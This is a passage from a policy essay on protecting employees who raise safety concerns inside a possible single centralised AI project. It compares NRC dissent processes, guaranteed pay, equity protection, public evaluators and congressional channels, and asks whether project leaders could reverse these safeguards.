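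Lochbaum (2018), a critic outside the agency, read the study more harshly. His *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* includes a leaked copy of a page that the agency had redacted. Everyone who answered the agency's 2016 survey of submitters said they had suffered for filing an opinion, though he admits that this may have been only one person. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and in all but one of his years there he heard from more NRC employees than from workers at all the country's nuclear plants combined. This may be partly because a plant worker can take a complaint to the NRC, while an NRC employee has no regulator above her own agency. Ruth would be in a similar position in a government project.

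The two sides in these disputes also want different things from the process. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an in-house review, collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders. People who had submitted objections mostly doubted that the processes worked well, while the managers who decided their cases mostly worried about the staff time involved. Harrison proposed letting a manager decide a case without a panel if it repeated an old issue, added nothing new, and had already been thoroughly reviewed. That would save time, and the submitter could still appeal. But Ruth's managers would say they had already reviewed her table thoroughly, and a busy official might agree.

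Quick decisions matter more in AI than in nuclear regulation. An earlier NRC directive allowed up to 120 days for a decision, with extensions for complex cases, and Harrison found that the agency's records supported complaints about delay. A correct decision is still useful after four months when a reactor may run for decades, but a frontier developer could release Ruth's model and start training its successor in that time. The panel would therefore protect the public only if the release waited for its decision.

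A single project would probably also rely on contractors, as the Energy Department does at its nuclear sites. Department officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, about a subcontractor who lost the work after reporting safety concerns, and about a contractor's employee who lost her job, allegedly for cooperating with the auditors (GAO 2016). GAO thought the department's reluctance to hold contractors accountable might make their employees less willing to trust official channels. So if a project opened its dissent process to contractors, someone would also need to discipline companies that punished people for using it.

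### Substitutes for a rival's job offer

These procedures help Ruth as long as she stays. A rival's job offer used to give her somewhere to go if she lost, but the procedures don't. The table lists safeguards that might partly make up for losing that option, along with the two internal procedures for comparison.

| Safeguard | Does it exist? | Steps it helps | Who could end it | Sabotage, leaks and mistakes |
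|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent panel | At the NRC, but only proposed for a single AI project | Reaching an audience, being believed | The project's leaders, or Congress if it is in law | Evidence stays inside, and reviewers can reject errors |
| Staff-triggered pause | In factories, but only proposed for AI | Getting action | The same | Short halts limit the damage |
| Guaranteed pay after a protected resignation | Apparently only an idea | Speaking | Whoever pays, unless the money is in a trust | Could pay people who were wrong, so needs a test of good faith |
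| Equity nobody can cancel | As company promises | Speaking | The company, unless contracts forbid it | The company can still sue over a leak |
| Public laboratories and evaluators | Yes, but without places reserved for leavers | Speaking, being believed | Legislatures and funders | Leavers bring secrets with them, but colleagues can check their claims |
| Legal-defence funds | Yes, for whistleblowers generally | Speaking | Donors | Lawyers can turn away weak cases and steer clients from unlawful leaks |
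| Support bodies such as AIWI | Yes | Speaking, reaching an audience | Donors, or a government that bans contact | Experts can catch mistakes, but may need secret details to do so |
| Access to legislators | In part | Reaching an audience, getting action | Congress, though the executive can obstruct it | Cleared committees can hear secrets |
| An international body | Only proposed | Reaching an audience, being believed | Member states | A government might treat a report as spying |

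None of these helps much with the first of the five steps, noticing the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse's reporting rules would help by requiring technical teams to test models at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The teams would report the results to the Board and the audit team as well as to managers. Urgent findings could go through a system like the one American intelligence agencies use for critical warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

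Guaranteed pay would come closest to replacing a rival's offer. British banks already do something similar to protect themselves, paying many people who resign to stay at home for some months before they join a competitor. In the earlier example, Ruth's job was worth 60 in pay and 40 in the work itself, and the best job outside frontier AI was worth 30, all of it pay. If a fund topped up her pay to 60, she would lose only 40 if dismissed. With an even chance of dismissal, her expected loss would fall from 35 to 20, the same as her expected gain from speaking, so she would be undecided.

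If she could also do related work at a public evaluator, and that work was worth 15 to her, her expected loss would fall to 12.5 and she would speak. Even if the lack of a rival had cut her chance of success from 20 percent to 15 percent, her expected gain would be 15, which is still more than her expected loss. In this example, she speaks only if she has both the money and the interesting work.

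Generous payments from the fund would also make a resignation less persuasive, because the employee would be giving up less. Some people who were just bored or tired would claim to be leaving over safety. The fund could require an employee to take her evidence to the dissent panel before resigning, and independent trustees could judge whether she had acted in good faith. She should not have to prove she was right, because if she did, only people with very strong evidence would risk applying. Outsiders could rely on the panel's findings rather than on how much she gave up.

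Protecting equity is simpler. OpenAI promised in 2024 not to cancel vested units, and writing such a promise into every employee's contract would make it harder to withdraw. Employees would still have a reason to want the share price to rise. Staff on a government project would probably have no shares. Federal law lets civil servants keep their pensions unless a court convicts them of treason, espionage or certain related crimes, so a pension is fairly safe for someone who uses official channels but less safe for someone who leaks secrets.

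Britain's AI Security Institute, a public evaluator, already tests frontier models and could hire Ruth, but it can test only the models that developers give it access to. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an American project, separate from the main one and perhaps in one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, to develop ways to check that countries obey a treaty limiting AI. Its security rules could be looser than the main project's. It could also serve as a refuge for dissenters, though she doesn't suggest this, because it would need people who know how frontier models are built and it would not answer to Ruth's old managers. The same government would still fund it.

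Safety staff can find a lawyer more easily than a comparable job. Whistleblower Aid, an American nonprofit, represented Frances Haugen, who gave internal Facebook documents to Congress and the securities regulator in 2021. AIWI helps insiders at AI companies put questions to independent experts. These organisations would be much more useful under a private monopoly than in a secret project, where Ruth's lawyer would need the government's permission to hear the facts of her case and an outside expert might not be allowed to see her table.

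A public office could do some of this work with more authority. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* proposes an office for the whole AI industry that would investigate tips and offer whistleblowers payment or protection. The office would have to process tips as well as attract them, so it would need staff who could tell Ruth's nine runs from a harmless glitch. If the government ran the only project, the office would be investigating its own employer unless it answered to Congress.

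Ruth could also write to a member of Congress. The First Amendment and a statute more than a century old protect federal employees who do this, but POGO thinks the protection is too weak in practice. In 2019 two members of Congress tried and failed to create a protected dissent channel for the Defense Department, a likely home for a single project. Legislators are a more useful audience than most because they can withhold money or summon Ruth's managers, but they would have to find their own experts to judge her evidence.

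Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos under a cover story, later argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should give citizens a right and a duty to report violations to an international authority. Something similar might work for AI if governments first agreed on limits whose violation an insider could report. Without a treaty, an American tester who sent her results to a foreign official would probably be committing a crime and might help a competitor's project catch up.

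### Could the leaders simply change the rules?

Hadshar and Davidson's objection, that leaders can reverse such rules more easily than they can abolish competition, applies to most of these safeguards.

The nuclear regulator's record supports them. In December 2014 its staff planned to have a process for responding to retaliation claims in place by June 2015. The reprisal study, which circulated inside the agency in January 2018, found no specific procedure for investigating reprisal against staff who raised concerns. In 2019 the NRC told Congress that its leaders would choose an approach by the end of June. This safeguard for dissenters was four years late even though nobody had repealed anything and the agency wasn't racing a competitor.

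A statute is harder to neglect, but a president can replace the people who apply it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, before his term ended. The members of Hastings-Woodhouse's Board would be appointed in much the same way.

Vacancies on a board can hurt employees or stop the project, depending on the law. When the board that hears civil servants' appeals had too few members, employees' cases stalled. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, the project needs the Board's approval before it can take its next major step. If Congress wrote the law strictly, a president who emptied the Board would halt his own project. He would more likely fill it with people who agreed with him, but he would have to nominate them, and senators could question them.

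A rule can also be harder to drop if a second party has agreed to it. The NRC's agreement with its employees' union forbids retaliation against anyone who uses the Differing Professional Opinions process, so managers can't remove that protection on their own. But a president can exclude an agency from collective bargaining on national security grounds, and a secret AGI project would be an obvious candidate.

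Leaders may have their own reasons to keep a dissent channel. The State Department created its channel partly because leaks were increasing during the Vietnam War. The NRC's study also warns that frightened employees may turn to Congress, interest groups or the media. Leaders who fear leaks would want staff to complain internally, but they could be satisfied with a channel that kept staff quiet without ever changing a decision. Most of the people Harrison asked agreed that the NRC would keep its processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to disagree.

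Expert support for such measures doesn't show that they would work inside a single project. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts, of whom between 66 and 75 percent, depending on the risk, agreed that whistleblower protections would reduce it. But the survey's premise was that the law would require each measure and competent regulators would oversee it, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would hold for a single project.

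Competition is less secure than their objection suggests. Ruth could lose her rival employers through a merger or one company's sudden lead, without anyone deciding to weaken dissent. Even while rivals exist, her managers don't have to answer her. A statute that made them prove the model safe would help her more than a job offer they could ignore. The objection is strongest against promises by the project's own leaders and weaker against a law that stops work when the overseers are absent, especially if some of the people who can enforce that law, or support Ruth, are paid by someone outside the project.

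### Acting before a merger

Many of these safeguards would be easier to create now, while staff still have bargaining power. Forethought favours measures that would be useful whether there were one project or several, and most of the safeguards in the table would qualify.

Some contract terms might survive a merger. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government could centralise development without nationalising companies, by compelling them to accept defence contracts and taking control of the necessary computing power, although lawyers dispute whether existing law allows this. In that case, Ruth would still work for her old company, and a term protecting her equity or guaranteeing her pay could still bind it. If the government hired her directly, she would probably need a new agreement.

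Money paid into an independent trust would be safer still. Paying 20 former employees $500,000 a year for two years would cost $20 million, which several frontier developers could easily afford together. A merged project could stop contributing, but it couldn't simply take back what its predecessors had given. But the trust couldn't get anyone access to the newest models. That would require a law or a binding contract between the project and an evaluator.

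A company could set up a dissent panel next month without any plan to merge, though people who oppose a merger may worry that good safeguards would make one easier to justify. The company's staff would find out whether managers accepted unwelcome decisions and whether people who objected later received poor reviews. If the panel was used against people who objected, staff could still go to work for a competitor.
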